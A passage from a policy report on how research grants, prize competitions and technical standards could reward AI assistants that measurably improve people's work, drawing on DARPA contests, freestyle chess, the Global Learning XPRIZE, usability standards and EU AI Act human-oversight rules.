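The US Air Force recently required a similar comparison. In its DASH 2 experiment, six company teams and one military team built AI tools to help battle management crews choose a weapon for a target. Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* explains that the developers first watched crews work without AI. The final demonstrations compared crews using the tools with crews working unaided.

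| Funder and programme | What it supports | Comparison of people with and without AI |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA, ASIST | AI advisors for teams | Required |
| US Air Force, DASH 2 | AI tools for battle management | Required |
| Schmidt Sciences, Brynjolfsson's project | Metrics of AI-augmented labour | The subject of the research, though not a general grant condition |
| NSF, all proposals | Research in most sciences | Could count as a broader impact |
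| UK AISI, Alignment Project | Research on AI alignment and control | Not named in the criteria, but possible in a relevant project |

Both programmes that require the comparison are military. Armed forces may later use the tools they pay for, so they have a direct reason to ask whether their own people do better with them. A science funder seldom uses what its researchers build, and researchers on its panels may care more about whether an idea is new. Health and education departments are more like the armed forces, because their staff would use the tools they fund.

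Acemoglu and colleagues recommend grants for research on designing AI that works well with people and helps them learn, but these grants would carry no reporting condition. UK AISI could soon add one to its own grants. AISI wrote in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to repeat the project in 2026 but expected to run other academic grant programmes.

### Paying for what other institutions need

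Grant conditions mainly bind universities, and a developer that takes no public research money can ignore them. Most frontier AI research now happens in companies. Industry hired close to 70% of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, according to figures that Acemoglu and colleagues cite.

Public money can still have a large effect in a small field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of technical alignment research, spent about $12 million on it in the year before the Alignment Project opened. UK AISI's coalition started with more than that. The US government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, and 1% of one year's spending would pay for nine of the five-product comparisons described earlier, at $3.3 million each.

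Economics also gives a reason to pay for tests with public money. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model a company that pays to improve a benchmark but captures only a share α of the value, because everyone can use the published scores. Society gains from more spending until the last dollar produces a dollar of value, but the company stops when the last dollar produces 1/α dollars. If α is 0.1, it stops while another dollar would still produce $10 of value in total. The company underspends because α is assumed to be below 1, and the model doesn't show how far below. The assumption seems reasonable for an uplift study, since a rival can read the results without paying for them.

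A funder could start with shared software. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, built a platform called Pairit and used it to randomly assign 2,234 people to human-human or human-AI teams that made advertisements. The human-AI teams produced 50% more advertisements per worker and better text, but the human-human teams produced better images. If researchers added groups in which one person or the AI worked alone, a platform like this could produce all three scores in the model condition.

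A standing pool of participants would probably help more. If the pool's managers have already tested everyone on similar work, researchers can adjust for differences in skill. This adjustment multiplies the number of people a trial needs by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the earlier scores and the new ones. With a correlation of 0.7, a trial that would have needed 800 people needs about 410. Agencies and safety institutes could use the same pool to test products on sale. The managers would have to replace members regularly, because people who take part in many AI trials become better at using AI than the workers they represent.

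Funders often pay to build a test and leave its upkeep to others. Academic researchers led development of SuperGLUE, a language benchmark that AI developers adopted widely. Esposito and Zhang note that models passed the human score on it within eighteen months. A participant pool would also need money every year for new tasks and new members, so a funder should budget for running it as well as setting it up.

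## Prize competitions

Research funders pay a team to attempt a plan they have read, while prize organisers can pay whoever achieves the result, regardless of the plan. But organisers must write a scoring rule before the contest begins. Competitors will build whatever scores well under that rule, and most AI contests have rewarded systems for working without people.

### Contests that excluded people

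In 2000, Congress set a goal for a third of the US military's ground combat vehicles to operate without crews by 2015. DARPA then ran three driverless-vehicle contests whose rules barred both drivers and remote control.

| Contest | Course | Result | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | None of 15 vehicles finished; the best covered about 7 miles | $1 million offered, nothing paid |
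| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | Five of 23 finished; Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours | $2 million |
| November 2007 | 60 miles of mock city streets with traffic | Six of 11 finished; Carnegie Mellon University's car won | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 |

DARPA also gave some of the 2007 teams up to $1 million each for development, so part of the money worked like a grant.

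Google hired Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team, and Chris Urmson, the technical director of Carnegie Mellon's team, for the self-driving project that became Waymo. Urmson later co-founded the self-driving company Aurora. Velodyne, a loudspeaker maker whose founder had entered the early contests, began selling the spinning laser sensor that most of the 2007 finishers used. DARPA could have spent the same prize money on equipment that made human drivers safer, but its rule rewarded only cars that could drive themselves.

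DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to August 2025 and offered $29.5 million in prizes, also scored systems working alone. They had to find and repair security flaws in open-source software. In the final, the seven systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted, repaired 43 of them, and found 18 real flaws as well. The winner, Team Atlanta, received $4 million. A repair earned up to six points and finding a flaw up to two, so teams had good reason to work on repairs. The volunteers who maintain open-source software still have to check a repair before they accept it, but teams earned no points for making that check easier.

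Contests like this can be cheap. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes adding AI-only teams to two hacking contests for people, with $7,500 in prize money. The best AI team finished in the top 5% of about 400 teams in one contest and the top 10% of about 8,000 in the other. A third category for people working with AI would have cost little more, but the organisers wanted to know what AI could do by itself.

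### How the ARC Prize got developers' attention

The ARC Prize Foundation is a small non-profit that tests AI on puzzles most people can solve. It launched its contest in 2024 with more than $1 million in prizes. Winners had to publish their code and use little computing power, so the money was of little interest to the largest developers, but they still wanted the score. OpenAI publicised its result in December 2024, and by the end of 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had also reported ARC scores for new models.

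The foundation kept its test puzzles secret, ran the official tests itself and published the cost of each result beside the score. It also had a simple message, which was that the puzzles were easy for people but not for leading models.

The ARC Prize Foundation's third test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive games without instructions. According to the foundation (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), people can solve all of them, while the best of the leading models scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with software that managed its context using a method OpenAI had designed, and OpenAI announced that the test was saturated. An assistive prize would face similar disputes over which set-up should count.

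### Freestyle chess

In freestyle chess, players could use any computer and consult anyone. (The name now also refers to Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions, as in ChessBase's *Carlsen's 21st official world title* (2026).) The first large tournament took place online in June 2005. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, beat a grandmaster, his strong partner and their computers by 2.5 to 1.5 in the final.

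The amateurs used three ordinary PCs. In their account, ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), they describe choosing a few promising moves, splitting the analysis between them and comparing the evaluations of several chess engines. They knew how each engine tended to misjudge positions, and Stephen had tried one opening in hundreds of games against engines. They won $10,000, largely because they were good at using chess software.

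Judging whether people added anything requires knowing how engines did alone. In the second tournament, an engine playing alone came third, and the organisers planned longer time limits to give people a bigger role (ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). In 2007, a 32-processor machine playing alone came first among 112 participants in a qualifying stage (ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). It finished sixth in the final. The winner was Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka and played with his wife, an international master (Nickel (2007), in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*).

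*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, uses a newer engine to compare the quality of play in 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 with that in about as many by computers alone. Freestyle players produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the engine's preferred moves, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'. The teams probably had some advantage in those years, but it depended on the measure.

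By 2014, human-engine teams had a small advantage over engines playing alone. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) gives results from a $20,000 tournament after 18 of its 29 rounds. The table shows games between these teams and engines alone.

| Games | Team wins | Draws | Engine wins | Teams' share of points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |
| 54 with the team playing White | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
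| 42 with the team playing Black | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |
| 30 against the engine Cryptic | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |

The teams had White more often, which is an advantage because White moves first. With equal colours they would have scored about 54%, with a 95% interval of roughly 49% to 60%, so chance could explain the lead. They had no lead against Cryptic, a private engine on powerful hardware. Nickel credits people with choosing better long-term strategies and weighing one engine's opinion against another's, but they also lost time and made operating mistakes. One player missed a win because he trusted engines that rated the position a draw.

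People may have kept a role for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the international federation allows engines. Jon Edwards, who won the world championship that ended in October 2022, says his long-term manoeuvres were "human inspired and directed", though he checked them by computer (Edwards (2023), in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*). This is his own account, and the players' results were close. According to a forum post, *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, only the last-placed player won or lost more than two games. Just as five-star ratings stopped distinguishing between cars, results can't show what each player is adding when nearly every game is a draw.

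The skill that people contributed also changed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players in conventional, centaur and engine tournaments, and found that their ability to work with engines was unrelated, or even negatively related, to their ordinary chess ability. Ciancarini and Pareschi add that once an engine is far stronger than its user, overruling it on a move is much more likely to do harm than good, though people may still help by choosing and configuring the software.

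Freestyle chess rewarded the best result from any combination of people and machines, so players had reason to intervene only as long as it helped. That rule was fair for finding the strongest chess, but it gave engine makers no particular reason to build engines that were good to work with, because the prizes went to players and nobody measured how much each engine improved their play.

### The closest precedents for an assistive prize

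IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a competition to combine human and machine forecasts of world events. Because it was a funded research programme, most of the money worked like grants. In one trial, 1,085 people forecast the answers to 398 questions over eight months. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* reports that the combined system was more accurate than a baseline without machine forecasts. Skilled forecasters who saw the machine's predictions also did better than those who saw only historical data, which is the comparison an assistive prize needs. According to IARPA, the programme's forecasts were 10% more accurate than human-only forecasts.

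A related public challenge gave entrants a stream of forecasts from a human crowd, which they could feed into their own software (HeroX). The organisers scored the software's final forecasts, so entrants had no reason to help the people in the crowd get better at forecasting.

The Global Learning XPRIZE is a closer model because it paid for what people learned. It offered $15 million for tablet software that could teach children reading, writing and arithmetic. Five of 198 teams became finalists and received $1 million each, according to EdSurge's *The 5-Year, $15 Million Global Learning XPRIZE Competition Is Over* (2019). The organisers then ran a 15-month randomised trial in Tanzanian villages. The $10 million grand prize was for the software whose users learned the most (Carnegie Mellon University's *What is the Global Learning XPRIZE?*).

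The trial included more than 2,000 children, but Language Magazine reports that judges found the results of the best two entries "indiscernible" and split the prize. The contest also mixed assistance with autonomy, since the software was supposed to help children but had to work without teachers. A prize for software that helped teachers teach would have needed a different trial.

No public prize from 2025 or 2026 appears to pay AI developers for how much their systems improve people's performance. Many programming contests let entrants use AI, but they reward the best finished work and have no comparison group.

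### A worked design

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest DARPA-style prizes for AI that makes workers' skills more valuable, but they give no scoring rule. DARPA's own rules excluded people from the task, so an organiser who copied them unchanged would reward automation.

Suppose a government wants a better assistant for spreadsheet work, such as finding errors and answering a manager's questions from the data. A prize could run like this:

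1. Each developer submits a fixed version of an assistant, with a common limit on computing costs per user. The organisers try every entry on 50 people for one session and choose five finalists.
2. The organisers recruit 2,520 office workers and test them all without AI. They then randomly assign 420 people to each finalist's assistant and 420 to a control group. The control group uses ordinary spreadsheet software, a search engine and a general chatbot of the kind many offices already have.
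3. Everyone practises for two hours a week for four weeks.
4. Everyone takes a test with their assigned tools. The tasks come from employers' real files, which no developer has seen.
5. Four weeks later, everyone does fresh tasks with the spreadsheet software alone.

Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two of five products takes about 670 people per group, by the sample-size formula given earlier. Using scores from the first test should reduce that to about 350 if they have a correlation of 0.7 with the later scores. Recruiting 420 per group allows one person in six to drop out. If weak users abandon a frustrating assistant, the average score of its remaining users will rise, so the organisers should count anyone who quits as having made no progress since the first test.

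An entry's score is

score = ½ × uplift + ½ × retained gain

where uplift is the difference from the control group in the test with tools, and retained gain is the difference in the later test without AI. Each point earns $50,000, up to $1 million per finalist. The results below are invented.

| | Test with tools | Later test without AI | Uplift | Retained gain | Score | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
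| Control group | 70 | 60 | – | – | – | – |
| Assistant C | 82 | 66 | 12 | 6 | 9 | $450,000 |
| Assistant D | 90 | 57 | 20 | −3 | 8.5 | $425,000 |

If the prize paid only for uplift, C would earn $600,000 and D $1 million, and developers would copy D.

With individual scores varying by 20 points, as in earlier examples, chance would typically move each team's score by up to a point, so C and D are effectively tied. Paying by the point makes this less of a problem, since neither team loses everything over half a point. The top scorer would receive a further $500,000, shared with any team the trial couldn't distinguish from it.

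| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Trial of 2,520 people at $400 each | $1.0 million |
| Payments to finalists | up to $5.0 million |
| Award for the top score | $0.5 million |
| Development support, $100,000 per finalist | $0.5 million |
| Screening, tasks, software and staff | $1.0 million |
| Total | up to $8.0 million |

The $400 covers 11 hours at $25, plus recruitment and scoring. The total is about half the purse of the Global Learning XPRIZE.

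A $1 million payment won't change the plans of a company with billions in revenue. Smaller firms might enter, but publicity alone may not attract them. Petrov and Volkov invited nine start-ups that build hacking AI to their contest, and none accepted. The organisers should therefore also buy popular assistants and test them without waiting for developers to enter, at about $168,000 for each extra group of 420. If the ranking became well known, large developers might start reporting their scores, as they did with the ARC Prize.

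### Should an assistant be allowed to do the task?

Assistant D could be a system that completes the spreadsheet while the user watches. An organiser might want to ban finished answers and allow only hints and checks. Such a ban would be hard to enforce, because a detailed enough hint amounts to an answer. It would also make some products worse, since a worker with a deadline may reasonably want the assistant to do the whole job.

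The later test deals with the problem more directly. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Compared with the control group, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. Students with a version designed to give hints did 127% better in practice and about as well in the exam. The prize could lead developers to find designs like the second one, without any rule about what an assistant may say.

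Participants should submit every answer themselves, so that a person has a chance to check it. The organisers should also run each assistant alone on the same tasks and publish the result. If the best assistant alone scores 95 and no team scores above 90, spreadsheet work is a poor subject for this prize, and the organisers should switch to work that depends on knowledge people have and the assistant lacks.

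Organisers could also discourage simple automation by paying for synergy. They could compare every team with the same AI system, one that no entrant controls, so that entrants would have no incentive to weaken their entry's solo performance.

Giving half the weight to unaided performance is a value judgement. Staff score 90 with D and 82 with C, so an employer who can always supply D may not care what they can do without it. The weight on unaided performance makes sense where staff have to notice the system's mistakes or carry on when it fails, as in a hospital, or where a government wants people to keep skills that their next employer will pay for. For other work, the prize should reward uplift alone.

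### When prizes have lasting effects

The best historical evidence comes from farming. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2012), Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas studied the Royal Agricultural Society of England's contests between 1839 and 1939. Prizes attracted many more entries and seem to have improved the quality of patents in the same fields. The society rotated some categories on a fixed schedule, so it couldn't simply have chosen fields that were already advancing. Medals mattered more than cash, perhaps because a medal helped a maker sell its machines. An assistive prize might similarly achieve more by offering a trusted label than by offering more money.

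A good score doesn't guarantee that anyone will use the winning product. In 2009 Netflix paid $1 million for software that predicted its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately. Netflix engineers Amatriain and Basilico (2012) explain in *Netflix Recommendations* that the company adopted two methods from an earlier stage of the contest but never used the winning combination. The extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work, and Netflix was moving from DVDs to streaming, where it had other ways to learn what people liked.

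The XPRIZE winners continued their work after the competition. XPRIZE's *Global Learning* says that one of them, onebillion, now reaches 750,000 children in 17 countries, and that the other winner's software has reached more than 14 million young people. These are the organiser's own figures, and they don't measure what the users learned. Both winners had to make their software open source, which let governments and charities adopt it without buying it.

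DARPA's driving contests had the largest effect, but it took a long time and a great deal of private money. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, thirteen years after the last race, and the armed forces missed the 2015 goal. Google paid for the years of work after the prize money ran out because it saw a huge market for driverless cars. The winner of a spreadsheet prize would also need a customer, and a government could become one by promising in advance to pilot the best assistant in its own offices.

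## Standards bodies and the laws that rely on them

A government agency, a safety institute and a prize organiser could measure the uplift of the same assistant and get figures that nobody can compare. One might give its control group a chatbot and another only a search engine. A technical standard is a published agreement on choices like these. Companies are normally free to ignore it, but a law or a contract can make it binding.

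Standards for testing products with people have existed for decades and contain much of what an assistive metric needs, but the newer AI standards make little use of them.

### How a standard is made

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, publish many of the standards that companies use worldwide. Their members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, and the two organisations run a joint committee on AI. A standard usually goes through five steps:

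1. A member proposes a project, and the committee's members vote on whether to start it.
2. Experts whom the members nominate write a working draft.
3. The committee comments on the draft and revises it until most members can accept it.
4. All national members get twelve weeks to vote and comment. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
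5. The members vote once more if the text has changed in substance, and ISO publishes it.

The whole process usually takes about three years. CEN and CENELEC, the European equivalents, work similarly, and their 34 national members hold the votes.

Many of the experts work for companies that will later have to meet the standard. Trade unions have an interest in whether AI helps workers, but they have less influence. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Smith counts 17 outside organisations, including the European Trade Union Confederation, that can comment on the European AI committee's drafts. Slides from a January 2026 event, published by CEN-CENELEC (2026), describe the confederation's right to give an opinion as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth". The confederation would need an expert in each of the 34 national bodies to influence the votes, and it doesn't have them.

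Outsiders also struggle to find out who writes the drafts. A civil society group complained that the standards bodies don't have to disclose this (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, 2025). In November 2026 the ombudswoman asked the European Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

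### How a voluntary standard gains force

A law can require a standard, as Section 508 does for accessibility. A 1995 US law directs federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards where practical, so an agency that wanted to score uplift would have good reason to cite a published method if one existed.

The European Union gives companies an incentive to follow standards. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. A company may comply in some other way, but it must then show that it meets the requirements, so most will probably follow the standard.

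Auditors can have a similar effect, since they need a written method to check a company against. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they incorporate national and international standards into their plans for catastrophic risks. If audit laws such as California's and Illinois's from 2026 let auditors choose their methods, a published standard would be an obvious choice. But a standard for measuring misuse uplift is more useful to an auditor checking safety claims than one for measuring how much a product helps an accountant. A legislature that wanted auditors to measure that help would have to add usefulness to what they examine.

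### Measuring people with products

ISO 9241-11, first published in 1998 and revised in 2018, defines usability as the extent to which particular users can reach particular goals in a particular setting with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely they reach the goals. Efficiency is the result relative to the time and other resources they use, and satisfaction covers how they respond to using the product.

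This definition fits AI assistants well. A caseworker's score out of 100 would measure effectiveness, and points per minute would measure efficiency. Separating satisfaction from the other two is also useful, because the programmers in METR's study believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. However, the definition describes how people do with a product and doesn't require a comparison with people who lack it. Testers could report that people score 82 with System A and omit that they score 60 without it.

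Large software buyers wanted usability test results they could compare. According to NIST's *IUSR Overview*, they could learn little about a product's usability before they bought it, and then paid for the resulting errors and retraining. In October 1997, NIST brought buyers and suppliers together to design a shared format for test reports, the Common Industry Format. It became an American standard in December 2001 and an international one, ISO/IEC 25062, in 2006.

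Such a report, according to NIST (1999), describes the product and its version, the number of participants and how the tester chose them, the tasks, the experimental design and any coaching, and gives averages with their standard deviations and standard errors. A buyer's specialist could use this to check or repeat the test. The format covers only the report, and ISO/IEC (2006) does not specify how to run the test.

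There is little evidence that buyers used the format. NIST's *IUSR Papers and Publications* lists four pilot studies and four European case studies, in which organisations used it for contracts on two websites, a travel management system and software for travel agents. NIST's *Industry Usability Reporting* claims use "across industry" but gives no count of purchases. Its specific examples are certifying health records and voting systems and testing biometric systems. The format seems to have become most established where a public body required it.

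The 1999 plan suggests why buyers didn't take it up more widely. NIST acknowledged that few purchasing departments could evaluate a usability test, so buyers needed their own usability specialists. NIST also expected many suppliers to share results only under non-disclosure agreements, so no magazine could print them side by side as *Consumer Reports* did with crash tests. Nobody certified that suppliers' figures were correct. An uplift report with the same weaknesses would probably have as little influence.

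Even with certification, the health-record vendors ran tests with too few participants. A 2007 draft of the federal voting guidelines proposed a pass mark. About 100 test voters would be given instructions on how to vote, and the accuracy of their marked ballots would have to reach a minimum score. The version adopted in 2021 requires makers to test with voters and report the results in the common format, but sets no minimum score.

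Makers of medical devices have to be more thorough. Under IEC 62366, the maker of an infusion pump must specify who will use it, identify the mistakes that could hurt a patient, try out early designs on users, and watch representative users do the dangerous tasks with the finished product. The FDA recognises the standard, and its own guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each group of users. That is enough to find a serious design flaw. If a confusing button causes one nurse in five to make a mistake, a test with 15 nurses has a 96% chance of showing the mistake at least once. But a comparison of two pumps with 15 people per group can reliably show that one is better only if the difference is about one standard deviation or more. The standard was written to prevent harm, and it does not require a control group or set a maximum error rate.

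### What AI standards measure

The published international standards on AI mostly concern models or companies. ISO/IEC TS 4213 sets out how to measure a model's accuracy at classification, which is an autonomy benchmark. ISO/IEC 25059 lists qualities an AI system should have, including that users can control it, but doesn't prescribe a trial of whether they can. ISO/IEC 42001 describes how a company should manage its AI work, and an auditor can certify a company under it without any human uplift study.

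NIST wants to speed up the process by writing "zero drafts", early texts that standards bodies can take over, and in 2025 it outlined one on testing AI. Its fuller guidance on evaluation, such as the AI 800-2 draft on automated benchmarks, mostly omits people. A companion report, AI 800-3, contains an idea that uplift studies need. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the larger set of similar questions. Accuracy on the larger set is less certain, and some pairs of models differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the larger set. An uplift study with four tasks has the same problem, because its tasks are a small sample of an office's work. NIST's statistical model treats questions as a sample from a larger set, and a tester could treat participants the same way, as mammography researchers already do with readers and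 cases.

The November 2026 draft on measuring uplift, described earlier, is the exception among these documents. It is still draft guidance, and a standards committee would have to adopt something like it to create a standard.

### Article 14 and the people who oversee AI

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

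All of this concerns what overseers are able to do, so a developer could comply by providing a clear display and a stop button, and the overseers might still miss most of the errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with empirical tests. An auditor using a checklist confirms that there is a stop button and that somebody told the overseers about automation bias. In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a while, and the tester counts how many bad outputs they catch.

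The second kind of test is close to an assistive metric. Let p be the share of cases the system gets right, c the share of its wrong answers that the overseer corrects, and f the share of its right answers that the overseer wrongly overrules. The team's accuracy is then

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

and the overseer improves on the system only if (1 − p)c is greater than pf.

The reviewer in the earlier example, with c at 50% and f at 5%, barely improved on a system that was right 90% of the time. If the developer improves the system to 98% and the reviewer doesn't change, the team is right only 94.1% of the time. To improve on the system alone, the reviewer would have to overrule fewer than about 1% of right answers. This treats all errors as equally bad, and a reviewer who catches the few that would ruin somebody's life may be worth having anyway. But developers and regulators can't know whether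 oversight still helps unless someone measures c and f again after each large improvement.

It is hard to measure how often overseers catch an AI system's errors. Estimating a catch rate of about 50% to within 10 points takes about 96 errors, and a system that is 98% accurate makes that many in about 4,800 cases, so the tester has to plant errors. Overseers who see an error every few cases may become more alert than they would be at work, just as radiologists in reader studies call back more healthy women for further tests than they do in a clinic.

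Langer and colleagues raise other difficulties. A result from one setting may not hold in another, since watching a vehicle takes sustained attention and reviewing job applications takes ethical judgement. Testers need training in psychology or a related field, and someone has to decide whether each software update requires a new study. But without a concrete standard, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. Langer and colleagues suggest running an empirical test when the result of a checklist is unclear. It would be better to also test some products chosen at random, because a clear checklist result can still be wrong.

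The EU's data protection supervisor also warns against treating human oversight as a "silver bullet", partly because people bring their own biases to it (EDPS, 2026).

### Does the European draft require a test?

CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard, prEN 18229-3, for Article 14. Its public contents list, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes a clause titled "Testing for automation bias". This clause is the most promising item in the European programme for anyone who wants assistive metrics. A developer could test for automation bias by giving people wrong recommendations and counting how many they accept, which would measure part of c. But the title would also fit a much weaker exercise, such as having experts inspect the interface.

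The clause takes up less than a page, sharing page 21 with a clause on awareness of automation bias and the beginning of the next topic. That is enough space to require a test, but hardly enough to specify the participants, the planted errors and the analysis. By comparison, the functions for overruling and stopping a system take up about two pages. Even if the final text requires a test with people, developers will probably have a lot of freedom in designing it.

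The standard would also miss many assistants, because Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. In 2026 the EU narrowed that category for AI inside regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that AI intended solely for "user assistance", convenience or similar purposes does not perform a safety function. The EU also replaced companies' duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff with a weaker duty to take measures to support it. Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light* points out that the new rule requires no specific outcome.

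Medical devices may offer the best opportunity. The same regulation requires the Commission to request standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and product-safety law. Under IEC 62366, device makers already watch users perform tasks where a mistake could cause harm. If a combined standard required them to include some wrong AI recommendations in those tasks, they could measure how well users oversee the AI with the participants they already recruit.

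### Standards that arrive after the models

The 2026 regulation also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers cited the late standards as one reason. A government that plans to base a law on an uplift standard should expect similar delays and start work on the standard well before the law.

The first AI Act standard to gain legal effect was EN 18286, on quality management. Its public enquiry opened on October 30, 2025 and closed on January 22, 2026. CEN and CENELEC had just adopted an emergency measure that let them skip the final vote after a successful enquiry and defer comments to the next edition (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)). EN 18286 still went to a final vote, which closed in June, according to CEN's *Artificial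 intelligence* (2026). The Official Journal cited the standard on October 14, 2026 (Digital Policy Alert). Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that the resulting presumption of conformity covers Article 17, on quality management. A company can't use the standard to show that people can oversee its product.

The oversight standard is further behind. It began as part of a document that also covered logging and transparency, according to ISS, Serbia's standards institute. Work on that document started in April 2024 (DIN), and the separate draft on oversight came out 28 months later, in August 2026. The German public enquiry ran until October 7. If the standard takes as long as EN 18286 did from enquiry to citation, it will gain legal effect around July 2027, about four months before the first deadline. That would leave developers little time to run a study and fix any problems they find.

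International standards work is no quicker. ISO and IEC began ISO/IEC 42105, a guide to human oversight, in August 2023. The draft for public comment appeared 27 months later (DIN's *Information technology*).

AI models change much faster than standards do. EN 18286 had finished its public enquiry before ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, and the standard still had no legal effect in September, when the best model scored above 60% on that test. If a committee had set the tasks for an uplift test in a 2024 standard, a model might now do all of them alone, and a pass mark from that year would be equally out of date.

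### MLPerf

MLPerf, a benchmark for AI hardware, shows how an industry group can move faster. Companies and universities launched it in 2018 and published the first results that December. The consortium MLCommons now runs it. In the main training test, each company reports how long its machines take to train a specified model to a specified quality. Everyone in the "closed" division uses the same model, so the results reflect the hardware and the software that drives it. Companies check one another's submissions before publication. New rounds take place about twice a year, and the consortium replaces outdated models.

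*MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2020), by Mattson and colleagues, compares the benchmark's first two rounds, from 2018 and 2019. The best results for 16-chip systems improved by an average factor of 1.3, even though the second round demanded higher quality. Mattson and colleagues attribute part of the gain to better software. Chips were improving anyway, so the comparison can't show how much the benchmark contributed, but makers clearly thought the results were worth competing for.

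A consortium for assistive metrics could copy MLPerf's twice-yearly rounds and mutual checking. Unlike MLPerf, it would have to pay for participants. At the earlier estimates, comparing five products twice a year would cost about $330,000 with online participants doing general tasks, and $6.6 million with specialists. AI developers would also be writing the rules for a test whose result depends heavily on the choice of tasks and participants. Chipmakers have the same conflict of interest, but they can check a rival's result by rerunning its code. AI developers couldn't repeat a rival's study exactly, because the participants would already have seen the tasks. Buyers should therefore have a majority of the votes on tasks and participants, and an independent body should recruit the participants.

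### What to put in the standard

A slow committee and a fast consortium can divide the work. The standard should contain only what will still be true in five years.

| Part of the measurement | Who should decide it | How often it should change |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of uplift and synergy, random assignment, rules for the control group, contents of the report | Standards body | About every five years |
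| Tasks, participants and the tools the control group uses | Safety institute, consortium or buyer | Every round |
| Pass mark, or the weight of uplift against price | Lawmaker or buyer | Every law or purchase |

Keeping the pass mark out of the standard also has a political advantage. How much uplift is enough depends on what a hospital or benefits office needs, and a committee that includes vendors' employees shouldn't decide that for them.

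The committee could build on the common format, whose 2025 edition covers several kinds of usability evaluation (ISO (2025)). An uplift report would need additional entries for the control group's scores and tools, the score of the system working alone, the exact model and settings, and the date after which the result no longer counts. ISO normally reviews its standards every five years, so the next regular chance to add them is around 2030. A purchasing agency could put the same entries in its next call for bids.

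## The commercial pull of autonomy benchmarks

AI developers have many customers besides the public bodies that hold these levers. A developer will work to improve its uplift score only if that pays more than its other options, and the most attractive option is often to build a system that does more work by itself.

### How much money the levers control

Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026). At that rate, they would spend about as much in a day and a half as the US government put into AI research each year between 2022 and 2024, which was roughly $3 billion.

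Government purchases of AI are harder to count. *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Spending by the U.S. Government* (Larson, Denford and colleagues, 2024) searched federal contract descriptions for "artificial intelligence" and found about $675 million in committed funds as of August 2023. Purchases have probably grown since, and the search missed AI that agencies bought under another name. A source told Reuters in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, and unnamed sources told Axios in September that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. If all $675 million had gone to these two companies and depended on uplift, it would have been about 0.5% of their combined annualised revenue.

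The comparison with capital spending exaggerates the problem, because a data centre can run an assistant as easily as an autonomous agent. Public institutions have to influence which systems developers build to run there, and that takes less money than building the data centres.

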